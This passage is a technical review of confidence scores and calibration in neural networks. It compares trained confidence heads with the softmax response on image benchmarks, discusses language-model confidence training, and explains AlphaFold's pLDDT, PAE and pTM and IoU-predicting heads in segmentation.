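| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.3, ECE 2.5 | 97.2, ECE 0.6 | 19.6, ECE 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 91.8, ECE 5.3 | 71.3, ECE 1.5 | 92.5, ECE 0.6 |

On CIFAR-100 with networks trained from scratch, the single loss gave much better calibration, but its accuracy was about one percentage point lower than CCL-SC's. The training loss of both two-phase methods jumped when they switched phases, and their ECE became unstable around the same time. In the last row, however, CCL-SC had both better calibration and higher accuracy. On SVHN, CCL-SC failed to learn the task but still had an ECE of 0.6%, because its confidence was as low as its accuracy.

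These methods differ in much more than their schedules, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the number of phases. Focal loss, also a single loss, had an ECE of 7.5% on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, about halfway between Socrates Loss and the two-phase methods. There is better evidence that the design of the loss matters from Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues' ablations, in which removing the focal factor, the running target or the penalty from their own loss hurt calibration more than accuracy.

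### Language models and multi-task networks

Training a language model's confidence in the same weights as its answers can make the answers less accurate. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards. Two existing methods, RLCR and DCPO, train confidence in the model's own weights, while a third, CoCal, trains a separate companion on the same attempts. After 120 training steps, the model's accuracy on five sets of problems was 9.9 percentage points lower with RLCR than with CoCal, and 5.0 points lower with DCPO.

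RLCR produced better confidence estimates than DCPO but lost more accuracy, and under both methods accuracy declined as the estimates improved. One would expect this pattern from conflicting gradients, but it doesn't prove that they caused it, because the methods also differ in how they reward and represent confidence. The comparison also covers only one model on one kind of task.

Shared weights don't always have this effect. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) finds directions in a model's internal representation that correspond to ambiguity. Its method, DART, then fine-tunes the model to estimate confidence better while encouraging the changes to stay within those directions. Confidence estimates improved across several models, with little or no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

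The two-parameter example shows how restricting an update can help. If the confidence loss may change only the second parameter, its gradient of $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ becomes $(0,\,0.8)$. The trunk then moves against $(1,\,0.8)$, and progress on the main task is back to 1. But progress on the confidence loss is only $-0.6+0.64=0.04$, so the trunk's movement barely helps the head. DART chooses directions for their connection with ambiguity, and these need not be at right angles to the main gradient. Its small loss of accuracy is therefore an experimental result that may not carry over to other models.

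There is much less evidence on how these arrangements affect the calibration of the main output. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) describes calibration across frozen and fine-tuned trunks as underexplored. It compares classification outputs on 11 frozen trunks, using 14 datasets of images, text and audio. Replacing a trained output with TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, greatly improved calibration and kept accuracy competitive. The choice of main output can therefore affect calibration even when the trunk is frozen, but these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of adding a confidence head beside it.

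No study in this section, whether of image classifiers or language models, trains the same network with a frozen trunk, jointly, and with a stop-gradient, and then measures the calibration of both outputs. None makes even a partial comparison for networks with several main tasks and a confidence head. Claims about how a shared trunk affects accuracy have some experimental support, but claims about its effect on calibration still rest mostly on argument.

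An engineer can run the missing comparison on a particular network with two full training runs. The first uses a stop-gradient, so the head does not affect the main output. The second removes the stop-gradient but keeps the same data, starting parameters and head design. Any difference between the two main outputs then comes from the head's gradient or from chance variation, which the engineer can measure by repeating the runs with other starting parameters. The trunk from the first run can also be reused for a frozen head and for a separate copy.

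The engineer should measure calibration before and after recalibrating every output on the same held-out examples. To compare the two heads, the engineer should count the wrong answers a user would accept from each at the same coverage.

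## Image classifiers: trained heads against the softmax response

The early evidence that trained heads improve on the softmax response for images came from the papers that introduced those heads. ConfidNet raised AUROC by at most 0.013, and SelectiveNet lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.89% to 2.43% at 90% coverage. Between 2022 and 2024, three other groups tested these methods on many more datasets. They found no trained head that consistently beat the softmax response, although one head did much better on one dataset.

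### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark, FD-Shifts, because researchers had been testing similar methods separately. No earlier study had compared ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's hint method, and Deep Gamblers, which adds an "abstain" class to the classifier, though all three produce a trained confidence score.

The benchmark trains classifiers on six datasets. Three are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The others are iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras), CAMELYON (patches of tissue that may contain a tumour) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories). After training, each classifier answers ordinary test images and some of these altered ones:

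- corrupted images, with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths,
- new variants of familiar classes, such as an unseen breed of an animal or tissue from another hospital,
- new classes that resemble the old ones,
- images from an unrelated task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as the main measure because it improves both when the classifier makes fewer mistakes and when the score ranks mistakes lower. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 62.3 means an average error rate of 6.23% among accepted answers. Monte Carlo dropout here averages the class probabilities over 50 passes and uses the highest average as the score.

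| Test images | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet | Hint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.22 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 7.27 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 | 327 |
| CAMELYON, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 282 |

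On ordinary test images, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than the softmax response on three datasets and a higher one on the other three. Most of the differences are small, and of the two large ones, one is in favor of each method.

On CAMELYON, ConfidNet halved the AURC compared with the softmax response. The classifier's accuracy was 94.0% with either score, and AUROC rose from 0.892 to 0.956, so the gain came from better ranking. CAMELYON has two classes, and for two-class problems Gollakota and colleagues' theorem suggests that a gain like this occurs because the classifier's probabilities are wrong for some groups of images. The softmax response had an ECE of only 0.01, so these errors must nearly cancel among images with similar scores. ConfidNet's own ECE was 0.05. ConfidNet is therefore better for choosing which patches to review, but a user who reads the scores as probabilities would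 have to recalibrate it first.

On iWildCam, ConfidNet ranked its answers much less well than the softmax response did. A random ranking would have an AURC of about 240, which is the classifier's error rate in thousandths, and a perfect ranking would have about 31. ConfidNet's AURC was 143, less than half of the way from random to perfect, while the softmax response got about 85% of the way. The cause is unclear. If the head used the same batch sizes as the classifier, it received about 65,000 updates, compared with 38,000 on CAMELYON and 86,000 on CIFAR-100, so too little training is not an obvious explanation.

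The hint method did worse than the softmax response on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest AURC of all the scores tested on convolutional networks, but its AUROC was 0.937, the same as the softmax response's. The lower AURC probably came from its slightly more accurate classifier (94.7% compared with 94.3%). DeVries and Taylor designed the method to detect unfamiliar images, but its results on that task were also mixed. One test measured how well each score separated house numbers from images that the classifier had labeled correctly. The hint method did slightly better than the softmax response after training on CIFAR-10 (AURC of 420 compared with 429) but worse after training on CIFAR-100 (617 compared with 533).

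The hint method was also badly calibrated. On SVHN, its ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.02 for the softmax response. One would expect this from a training budget that sets the average score regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

Jaeger and colleagues' version of ConfidNet had a much lower AURC on CIFAR-100 than the original, 72.7 compared with 108, so a bad implementation is unlikely to explain their results. They used a slightly smaller network, added masked patches to the training images, and kept the head from the last epoch instead of picking the best one on validation data. The softmax response improved even more, from 113 to 70.2. Different data splits may explain part of these improvements, but better training of the classifier evidently had a much larger effect than the choice between the two scores, which differed by five points in the original paper.

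### Better AUROC, worse AURC

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the softmax response (0.889 compared with 0.874) but a worse AURC. This is possible because the two scores came from different classifiers. For each score, Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to decide whether to train the classifier with dropout. They chose dropout for ConfidNet but not for the softmax response, and the classifier with dropout was less accurate.

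The effect of accuracy can be separated from the effect of ranking. If a classifier has error rate $e$, a perfect ranking of its answers has an AURC of

$$e+(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

No score can go below this floor, and any excess over it comes from imperfect ranking. The next table shows the formula applied to the CIFAR-100 results, with values again multiplied by 1,000.

| Score | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Floor | Distance above floor |
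|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response, no dropout | 75.1% | 0.874 | 70.2 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Softmax response, dropout | 73.3% | 0.873 | 77.4 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| ConfidNet, dropout | 73.3% | 0.889 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 33.3 |

The middle row comes from a separate test of numerical precision in the same study. Its accuracy matches that of ConfidNet's classifier, so the two rows probably describe the same network. If so, ConfidNet improved on its own classifier's softmax response, from 77.4 to 72.7. But training without dropout improved the softmax response by more, without extra computation.

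An engineer might want to combine ConfidNet with the more accurate classifier. Jaeger and colleagues had that option but chose dropout for ConfidNet based on the validation images, so the combination presumably did worse. They had only 1,000 validation images, so the choice could have been partly luck.

The original ConfidNet paper also reported a higher AUROC for ConfidNet than for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FD-Shifts reproduces this result, but Monte Carlo dropout has the lower AURC on both datasets because averaging many passes makes the answers more accurate. A user who can run 50 passes per image would accept fewer wrong answers with Monte Carlo dropout than with ConfidNet.

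### A rounding error in the softmax response

The softmax response can also lose a comparison because of the way computers store numbers. The top-class probability depends on how far the largest logit is above the others:

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne\hat k}e^{-(z_{\hat k}-z_j)}},$$

where $\hat k$ is the predicted class. When the gaps are large, the sum is tiny. A 32-bit number has room for only about seven significant digits, so with a single serious rival, a gap of more than about 17 makes the computer store the probability as exactly 1. At 16 bits this happens at a gap of about 8, and at 64 bits at about 37.

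Suppose the logit gap is 18 on one image and 30 on another. The rival class has a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ on the first image and $9\times10^{-14}$ on the second, so the first answer is more doubtful. At 32 bits, both scores round to 1 and can no longer be used to rank the two images.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem after storing logits at 16 bits to save disk space. They then found that 32 bits, the usual setting, also gave too little precision for their vision transformer, whose logits were further apart. The table compares 32 and 64 bits.

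| Network and dataset | Scores rounded to 1 at 32 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits | AURC × 1,000, 32 bits | AURC × 1,000, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.937 | 0.937 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 2.3% | 0.873 | 0.873 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 0.859 | 0.949 | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 0.889 | 0.944 | 4.56 | 1.89 |

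Rounding more than tripled the transformer's AURC on CIFAR-10. Converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax fixes this, as does first dividing them by a temperature, which shrinks the gaps between them. Converting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help because rounding has already discarded the information.

The main FD-Shifts results use 64-bit precision. Jaeger and colleagues tested trained heads only on convolutional networks, where rounding error hardly matters, so rounding is unlikely to explain the gains that the ConfidNet paper reported on similar networks. But in a 32-bit comparison on an accurate transformer, a head could appear to beat the softmax response simply because its scores have fewer ties.

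Using the logits directly avoids the rounding, but in FD-Shifts the largest logit was worse than the softmax response at ranking mistakes on most ordinary test sets. In 2024, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* proposed two scores based on margins between logits instead, mainly because the softmax response's ranking depends on the scale of the logits. This dependence is why temperature scaling can reorder images. Ranking by the difference between the two largest logits gives the same order when all logits are rescaled by the same factor.

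### Medical images

A doctor who relies on a confidence score needs it to work on the kinds of images the system normally sees. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on such images. Its six datasets cover colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The retina test set has 42,670 images, while the entire breast dataset has 780.

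Bernhardt and colleagues chose AUROC over AURC, the opposite of Jaeger and colleagues' choice, because they wanted to measure only how well a network detects its mistakes. An ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than a single network, so its AURC would be lower even if it were no better at detecting them. The team trained all the networks with dropout so that differences in training would not distort the comparison. They also measured how many wrong answers a user would accept when the threshold lets through 80% of the correct ones.

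No score consistently beat the softmax response on either measure. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than a single network on all six datasets (92.1% compared with 90.2% on the CT slices, for example), but they did not consistently have a higher AUROC. The softmax response therefore did well in both 2022 benchmarks, even though they use different measures. But it was far from sufficient for clinical use. An AUROC above 0.75 was achievable on every dataset, but on most of them a user who accepted 80% of the correct answers would also have accepted a large share of the wrong ones.

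The medical results are weaker evidence against ConfidNet than they first appear, because Bernhardt and colleagues trained its head on the frozen classifier but left out the second stage, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the trunk. In Corbière and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the head trained on the frozen classifier only matched the softmax response, and ConfidNet did better only after the copy was fine-tuned. Bernhardt and colleagues also repeated their experiments on two other network designs, but left out ConfidNet because of the computation it required.

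### Selection head or better classifier?

It is hard to tell which part of SelectiveNet produces its gain. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, SelectiveNet was the first method to address selective classification by changing the network's architecture. Its selection head trains together with the classifier, so when Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with the softmax response of an ordinary classifier, both the classifier's answers and the confidence score differed.

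In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested whether SelectiveNet's advantage comes from its selection head. They kept the trained network but ignored its selection output, and used its class probabilities to choose which inputs to answer. This should have made the results worse if the selection head were responsible for the advantage. They report that the results improved on every dataset and at every coverage they tested, and conclude that methods like SelectiveNet succeed because they train a classifier that generalises better.

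This result fits how SelectiveNet learns, since an ideally trained selection head gives every accepted answer the same score. The class probabilities still vary among those answers, so they can also be used at coverages the network wasn't trained for.

FD-Shifts contains a similar comparison for Deep Gamblers. When networks were trained with the Deep Gamblers loss, their softmax response, averaged over dropout passes, had a lower AURC than the method's own abstention score on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, the softmax response had an AURC of 66.3, compared with 89.8 for the abstention score. On three of the six, this softmax response was the best of all the scores tested on convolutional networks. The comparison isolates the effect of the score less well than Feng and colleagues' swap, because the dropout passes also help and Jaeger and colleagues tuned the loss separately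 for each score.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Researchers who propose a selective classification method usually test it on fewer than ten datasets, nearly all of them image datasets. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They tuned each method, set its threshold on held-out examples for seven coverages between 70% and 99%, and measured the error rate among accepted answers. To make the datasets comparable, they divided this error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

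The softmax response of an ensemble of ten networks had the lowest average error, followed by that of a single network. The table shows relative error rates on datasets with more than two classes. The bottom two methods both train a separate score on half of the training data, one to predict the loss and the other to rank it.

| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response, ten networks | 0.182 | 0.117 |
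| Softmax response, one network | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Trained to rank the loss | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Trained to predict the loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble's error is about 8% lower than that of the single network at both coverages. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from more accurate answers, which agrees with the medical results.

The trained scores in the bottom rows have two problems. At 99% coverage, a user accepts nearly every answer, so the difference between 0.197 and 0.256 mostly reflects a weaker classifier that learned from only half of the data. At 70% coverage, the error of the method that predicts the loss has not fallen, so on average its score was useless for deciding which answers to reject. Training on held-out mistakes is sound in principle, but here it reduced accuracy and did not rank the answers well.

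ConfidNet and SelectiveNet also performed significantly worse than the best methods in at least one of the comparisons. However, most methods were statistically indistinguishable, with 8 to 14 in the top group depending on coverage and task type. Pugnana and colleagues trained each network on a single split of the data and resampled only the test set, so their tests do not account for chance differences between training runs. Their main rankings also combine image and tabular data, which makes them less specific to image classifiers than the results of the other two benchmarks.

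Pugnana and colleagues also tested Feng and colleagues' proposal to replace SelectiveNet's selection head with the softmax response. SelectiveNet with its own head was significantly worse than the top methods at least once, while SelectiveNet with the softmax response never was. This supports the swap only weakly, because both versions were significantly worse at least once when Pugnana and colleagues added the average entropy of the class probabilities to the loss, a change inspired by Feng and colleagues' proposal. The benchmark also gives no reason to prefer this version of SelectiveNet to an ordinary network with the softmax response, which is simpler to train.

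Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments are consistent with this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the gain from their small loss predictor grew during training for an ordinary network but stayed small for an ensemble. A trained head seems to help most when the classifier's own confidence is poor, and engineers can often improve that confidence in other ways.

A method can also have a low error rate on the answers it accepts while rejecting one class disproportionately. Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods did this to the rarer class on seven two-class datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of the examples. SelectiveNet was the worst. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the accepted examples was only 0.375 times its share of all examples. For instance, if 20% of patients had a disease, only 7.5% of the accepted patients would have it. The two methods that avoided this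 imbalance aim to preserve the classifier's ability to rank the two classes, instead of minimising errors among accepted answers.

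## Confidence heads in protein structure, segmentation, detection and speech systems

An image classifier gives its top class a probability, and it has been hard to train a head that improves on it. Many other networks return an answer without such a number: Google DeepMind's AlphaFold returns the positions of a protein's atoms, a segmentation network returns a mask (the set of pixels that belong to an object), and a speech recogniser returns a transcript. Some of these networks compute probabilities for single pixels or words, but these do not directly measure the quality of the whole answer, so engineers often train a head to estimate it.

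It is also harder to say what counts as a right answer. A predicted protein structure is always off by some distance, so most of these heads predict a degree of quality $Q$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration then means that the score equals the average quality:

$$\mathbb E[\,Q \mid s=v\,]=v.$$

This does not mean that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are good enough to use. All of them could have a quality of 0.8, or 80% could be perfect and the rest worthless. A user who needs a quality of at least 0.9 could use none of the answers in the first case and 80% in the second.

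### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts this shape from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Its best-known confidence score is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. For each residue, a head estimates the LDDT, which measures how well the prediction matches an experimental structure.

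*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how to compute the LDDT. One takes all pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, usually within 15 ångströms (Å, a tenth of a nanometre) for proteins, and checks how well the prediction preserves their distances. For residue $i$ with a set of neighbours $N_i$, real distances $d^*_{ij}$ and predicted distances $d_{ij}$, this gives

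$$\mathrm{LDDT}_i=\frac14\sum_{\delta\in\{0.5,1,2,4\}}\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\mathbf 1\bigl[\,|d_{ij}-d^*_{ij}|<\delta\,\bigr].$$

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 16 to within 1 Å, and 19 to within both 2 Å and 4 Å. The four shares are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so the LDDT is their average, 0.80, or 80 on the usual 0–100 scale. AlphaFold 2's head predicts a version that uses only the central carbon atom (Cα) of each residue.

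The head reads 384 numbers for each residue at the end of the network. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe, it predicts the LDDT in bins. It gives each bin $b$ a probability $p_b$, and its loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p_{b^*}$, where $b^*$ is the bin that contains the real value. The score is the mean of this distribution:

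$$\mathrm{pLDDT}=100\sum_b p_b\,v_b,$$

where $v_b$ is the centre of bin $b$. As with correct/wrong labels, cross-entropy leads an ideally trained head to calibrated scores, apart from rounding.

The bins contain more information than the mean. If the head assigns all of one residue's probability to the bin at 70 and splits another's equally between the bins at 45 and 95, both residues have a pLDDT of 70. But the predicted probability of an LDDT of at least 80 is zero for the first residue and 50% for the second. This probability is the sum of $p_b$ over the bins above 80. AlphaFold's structure files contain only the mean, so their users can't calculate it.

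Because LDDT uses only nearby atoms, it gives little information about how distant parts of a protein fit together. AlphaFold's other main output, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers this. University of Virginia's *Confidence Metrics* defines PAE as the expected position error at residue X when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue Y. The result is a table with one row and one column per residue. The PAE head computes these values from the trunk's representation of residue pairs, again as a distribution over bins.

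The same distribution gives an estimate of the TM-score, a common measure of overall agreement between two structures. If $e_{ij}$ is the error at residue $j$ after aligning on residue $i$, the estimate for a protein with $N$ residues is

$$\mathrm{pTM}=\max_i\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+(e_{ij}/d_0)^2}\right].$$

The constant $d_0$ grows with protein length and is about 5.3 Å for 200 residues. For complexes of several chains, a variant called ipTM counts only pairs of residues in different chains.

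A protein might have two rigid parts of 100 residues each, joined by a flexible hinge. If the expected errors are 1 Å within each part and 15 Å between them, the terms in the sum are about 0.97 for pairs of residues in the same part and 0.11 for pairs in different parts, so pTM is about 0.54. But pLDDT could be above 90 for nearly every residue, because each part is accurate on its own. A user who looks only at pLDDT could wrongly assume that the predicted relative position of the two parts is reliable.

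### Three ways to attach the head

AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, an open-source system modelled on AlphaFold 3, attach their confidence outputs differently.

| System | What the confidence part reads | Its size | Does its loss change the trunk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | the network's final representations | small networks per residue, one linear layer for pairs | yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | the trunk's representations and the predicted structure | four large layers | no |
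| Boltz-1 | the input, the trunk's representations, the predicted structure and internal states from its generation | a full trunk with 48 large layers | no, only its own copy |

In AlphaFold 2, the pLDDT loss is one of several auxiliary losses that train the whole network together with the main loss. The network produces a complete structure in every training step, so the real LDDT of that structure can serve as the target. Jumper and colleagues added the pairwise error output later by fine-tuning the trained models.

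AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It generates a structure by diffusion, starting from random positions and removing noise in many steps. Each training step covers only one noise level, so it doesn't produce a complete structure whose errors the confidence head could learn to predict. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a "mini-rollout", which generates a whole structure during training in fewer, larger steps. The differences between this structure and the experimental one provide the targets for the confidence head, which predicts pLDDT for each atom, PAE for each pair, and the error in each pairwise distance.

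A stop-gradient keeps the confidence loss from changing the rest of AlphaFold 3. The confidence head has four layers of the same type as the trunk's 48, which allow some further processing of the trunk's information for estimating confidence. The head also takes the distances in the generated structure as input. Without them, it would give the same score to every structure generated from one trunk representation, and the scores could not be used to pick the best.

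In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues train the confidence model separately, after the structure model. They start it from the trained trunk's weights and train all of it on the confidence task. They were inspired by the reward models used with language models, which engineers often build by fine-tuning a copy of the language model. Training the two models separately also let them experiment on each one independently.

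Boltz-1's design resembles ConfidNet's second stage but requires more computation. The trunk runs once per complex, while the confidence model runs once for each generated structure because its input includes that structure. For five structures from one trunk run, the confidence model would need $5\times48=240$ large layers, compared with 20 in AlphaFold 3's design. The computation in each layer grows with the cube of the number of residues and atoms it processes.

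Wohlwend and colleagues published this description before the large confidence model had finished training. Their benchmark scores the best of five structures on each measure, so it shows how good the structures can be but not whether the confidence model would have picked them. The 2025 successor, Boltz-2, still uses this design, and NVIDIA's documentation page *mit / boltz2* lists its confidence module separately from the trunk.

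AlphaFold 2's confidence output also affects structure prediction through the training data. Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict about 350,000 structures, kept a high-confidence subset, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of that subset and experimental structures. This considerably improved accuracy. A stop-gradient would not block this effect, because it comes from the choice of training examples.

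### How well pLDDT matches real accuracy

Google DeepMind tested pLDDT on proteins whose structures became public after the training data cutoff. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compares pLDDT with the real LDDT on 10,215 chains, about 2.8 million residues in total, and describes pLDDT as well calibrated. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) summarises DeepMind's results as showing that pLDDT was equally likely to be too high or too low and had a correlation of 0.76 with the real LDDT.

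A calibrated score accounts for a share of the variance in quality equal to its squared correlation with quality, here $0.76^2\approx0.58$. The other 42% is variance among residues with the same pLDDT.

For an independent check of AlphaFold 2, Terwilliger and colleagues collected all 215 protein structures that had become public over six months and that crystallographers had solved with a method typical of harder cases. They used the 102 with the best data for most comparisons. They laid each prediction over the experimental structure and measured the distances between matching Cα atoms.

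| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Errors clearly increase as pLDDT falls. But if a user counts any error above 2 Å as wrong and accepts only residues with pLDDT above 90, coverage is 86% and the error rate drops only from about 13% to 10%. The accepted residues still include about two-thirds of these errors. The AUROC computed from these four bands is about 0.62. The exact scores would probably give a higher value, since the bands hide differences within them.

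These numbers understate how well pLDDT predicts local accuracy, which is all it is meant to predict. If half of a protein is rotated slightly relative to the other half, its atoms can be more than 2 Å out of place while nearly all the local distances are right. Terwilliger and colleagues found this kind of distortion, with distances typically off by 0.1 Å between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart and by 0.7 Å between atoms about 50 Å apart. When they smoothly deformed the predictions to remove large-scale differences, the errors shrank at every confidence level. *Fold or flop*, which assesses AlphaFold predictions for whole proteomes, also stresses that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy.

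Terwilliger and colleagues also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same molecule in different crystal forms, and found that 5% of Cα atoms were more than 2 Å apart. So up to half of the 10% might reflect real differences between crystals.

Other errors are local. In one protein, the backbone of a six-residue stretch was wrong even though its pLDDT was above 90. Errors in side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, were more common. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% had side chains that differed substantially from the experimental structure, and 7% had side chains that were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. For the pairs of crystal forms, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. The 7% rate was the same among residues that the original publications had singled out as important. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT target is computed only from Cα distances,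 so a misplaced side chain doesn't directly lower it. Side-chain errors matter in drug design because drugs often bind to side chains.

The sample had an unusually high share of high-confidence residues. In the predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of residues have a pLDDT above 90, and 42% are below 70. The table's lower bands are therefore based on few residues, and its overall error rate does not apply to the human proteome.

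*AlphaFold two years on* reports that the two main crystallography software suites convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor, which describes how uncertain or mobile an atom's position is. Crystallographers can then give less weight to doubtful parts of a prediction without classifying each residue as right or wrong.

### Disorder, alternative shapes and complexes

Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually represents these disordered regions as long, loose ribbons with a low confidence score (pLDDT). A low score can therefore indicate disorder, but it can also mean that the region has a definite shape that the network failed to predict. Many of the low-confidence regions in human proteins are probably disordered.

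AlphaFold 3's diffusion method tends to produce false compact structure in disordered regions, because it always generates sharply defined local shapes. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data. Those structures show disordered regions as extended ribbons, and the network learned to do the same. They report that the remaining false regions typically have very low confidence, so checking pLDDT would usually warn a user who could be misled by the picture alone.

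Confidence scores are harder to interpret for proteins that switch between shapes. Cereblon, part of the cell's system for disposing of proteins, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when certain small molecules are. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both situations. The confidence head's targets come from individual experimental structures, so a high score means that the prediction should match a structure like those in the database. If nearly all the known structures of a protein were closed, even a calibrated head would give the closed shape a high score, including when the protein was open in the user's experiment. If the known structures were evenly split, and the prediction had an LDDT of 95 against one shape and 55 against the other, the best score would be the average, 75. The user might then wrongly conclude that the prediction is a mediocre match for both shapes.

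For complexes, Abramson and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3's confidence with its accuracy on structures released between May 2022 and January 2023. They describe the scores as well calibrated. The pLDDT plot bears on that claim because its accuracy measure is close to the head's training target, but the ipTM plot uses DockQ, a different measure of how well a predicted interface matches the real one. An ipTM of 0.8 is not a prediction that DockQ will be 0.8, so a rising curve in that plot is evidence of discrimination only. The comparison also included proteins similar to those in the training data, and the fit could be worse for less similar ones.

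Antibodies provide a good test of discrimination because AlphaFold 3 often has to generate many structures before one is right. Abramson and colleagues ranked the structures by ipTM and found that the top-ranked one kept improving as they increased the number of random starts from 5 to 1,000. Random ranking would not produce this improvement. But picking the highest of thousands of scores also favours structures whose scores are too high by chance, so the top-ranked structure's ipTM is likely to overstate its quality, even if ipTM is accurate for a typical structure.

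Some errors also require explicit checks. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the mirror image of part of a molecule or puts two atoms in the same place. In a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, Abramson and colleagues divided a structure's ranking score by 100 if the small molecule had either fault, and still found mirror-image errors in 4.4% of cases. The public AlphaFold Server also adds penalties for overlapping atoms and spurious structure to its ranking score. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, therefore advises using that score only to rank structures. A user judging a single structure should look at pLDDT, PAE and ipTM.

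### Masks and boxes

The standard quality measure for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for a perfect mask and 0 for one that misses the object entirely. IoU for boxes is the same ratio, calculated from their areas. If a predicted box has the correct size of 100 by 100 pixels but is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels, the union is 12,000 and the IoU is 0.67.

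Detection systems traditionally ranked their masks and boxes by the class score, which estimates how likely the object is to be a dog, for example, but not how well the outline fits. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) compared this score with the actual IoU of masks from Mask R-CNN and found that the two were not well correlated. It adds a head that predicts the IoU from the predicted mask and the image features of the region. The head has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, according to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020). The system multiplies the class score by the predicted IoU, so a confidently recognised dog with a poor outline moves down the ranking.

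The product can be read as the expected quality of a prediction when a wrong class counts as zero and a right class counts as its IoU. That expectation is the chance that the class is right times the expected IoU given that it is right, so it differs from both the chance of being right and the expected IoU. A box detector can use the same design, with the IoU of its boxes as the target. This also helps it choose among overlapping boxes for one object, since the box with the highest class score may not fit best.

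Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, uses a quality head to choose among masks. When a user clicks on an object in an image, the network can return several masks, because one click is often ambiguous. For example, a point on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the whole person. The quality head, trained with squared error, predicts the IoU of each mask, and the system picks the mask with the highest prediction.

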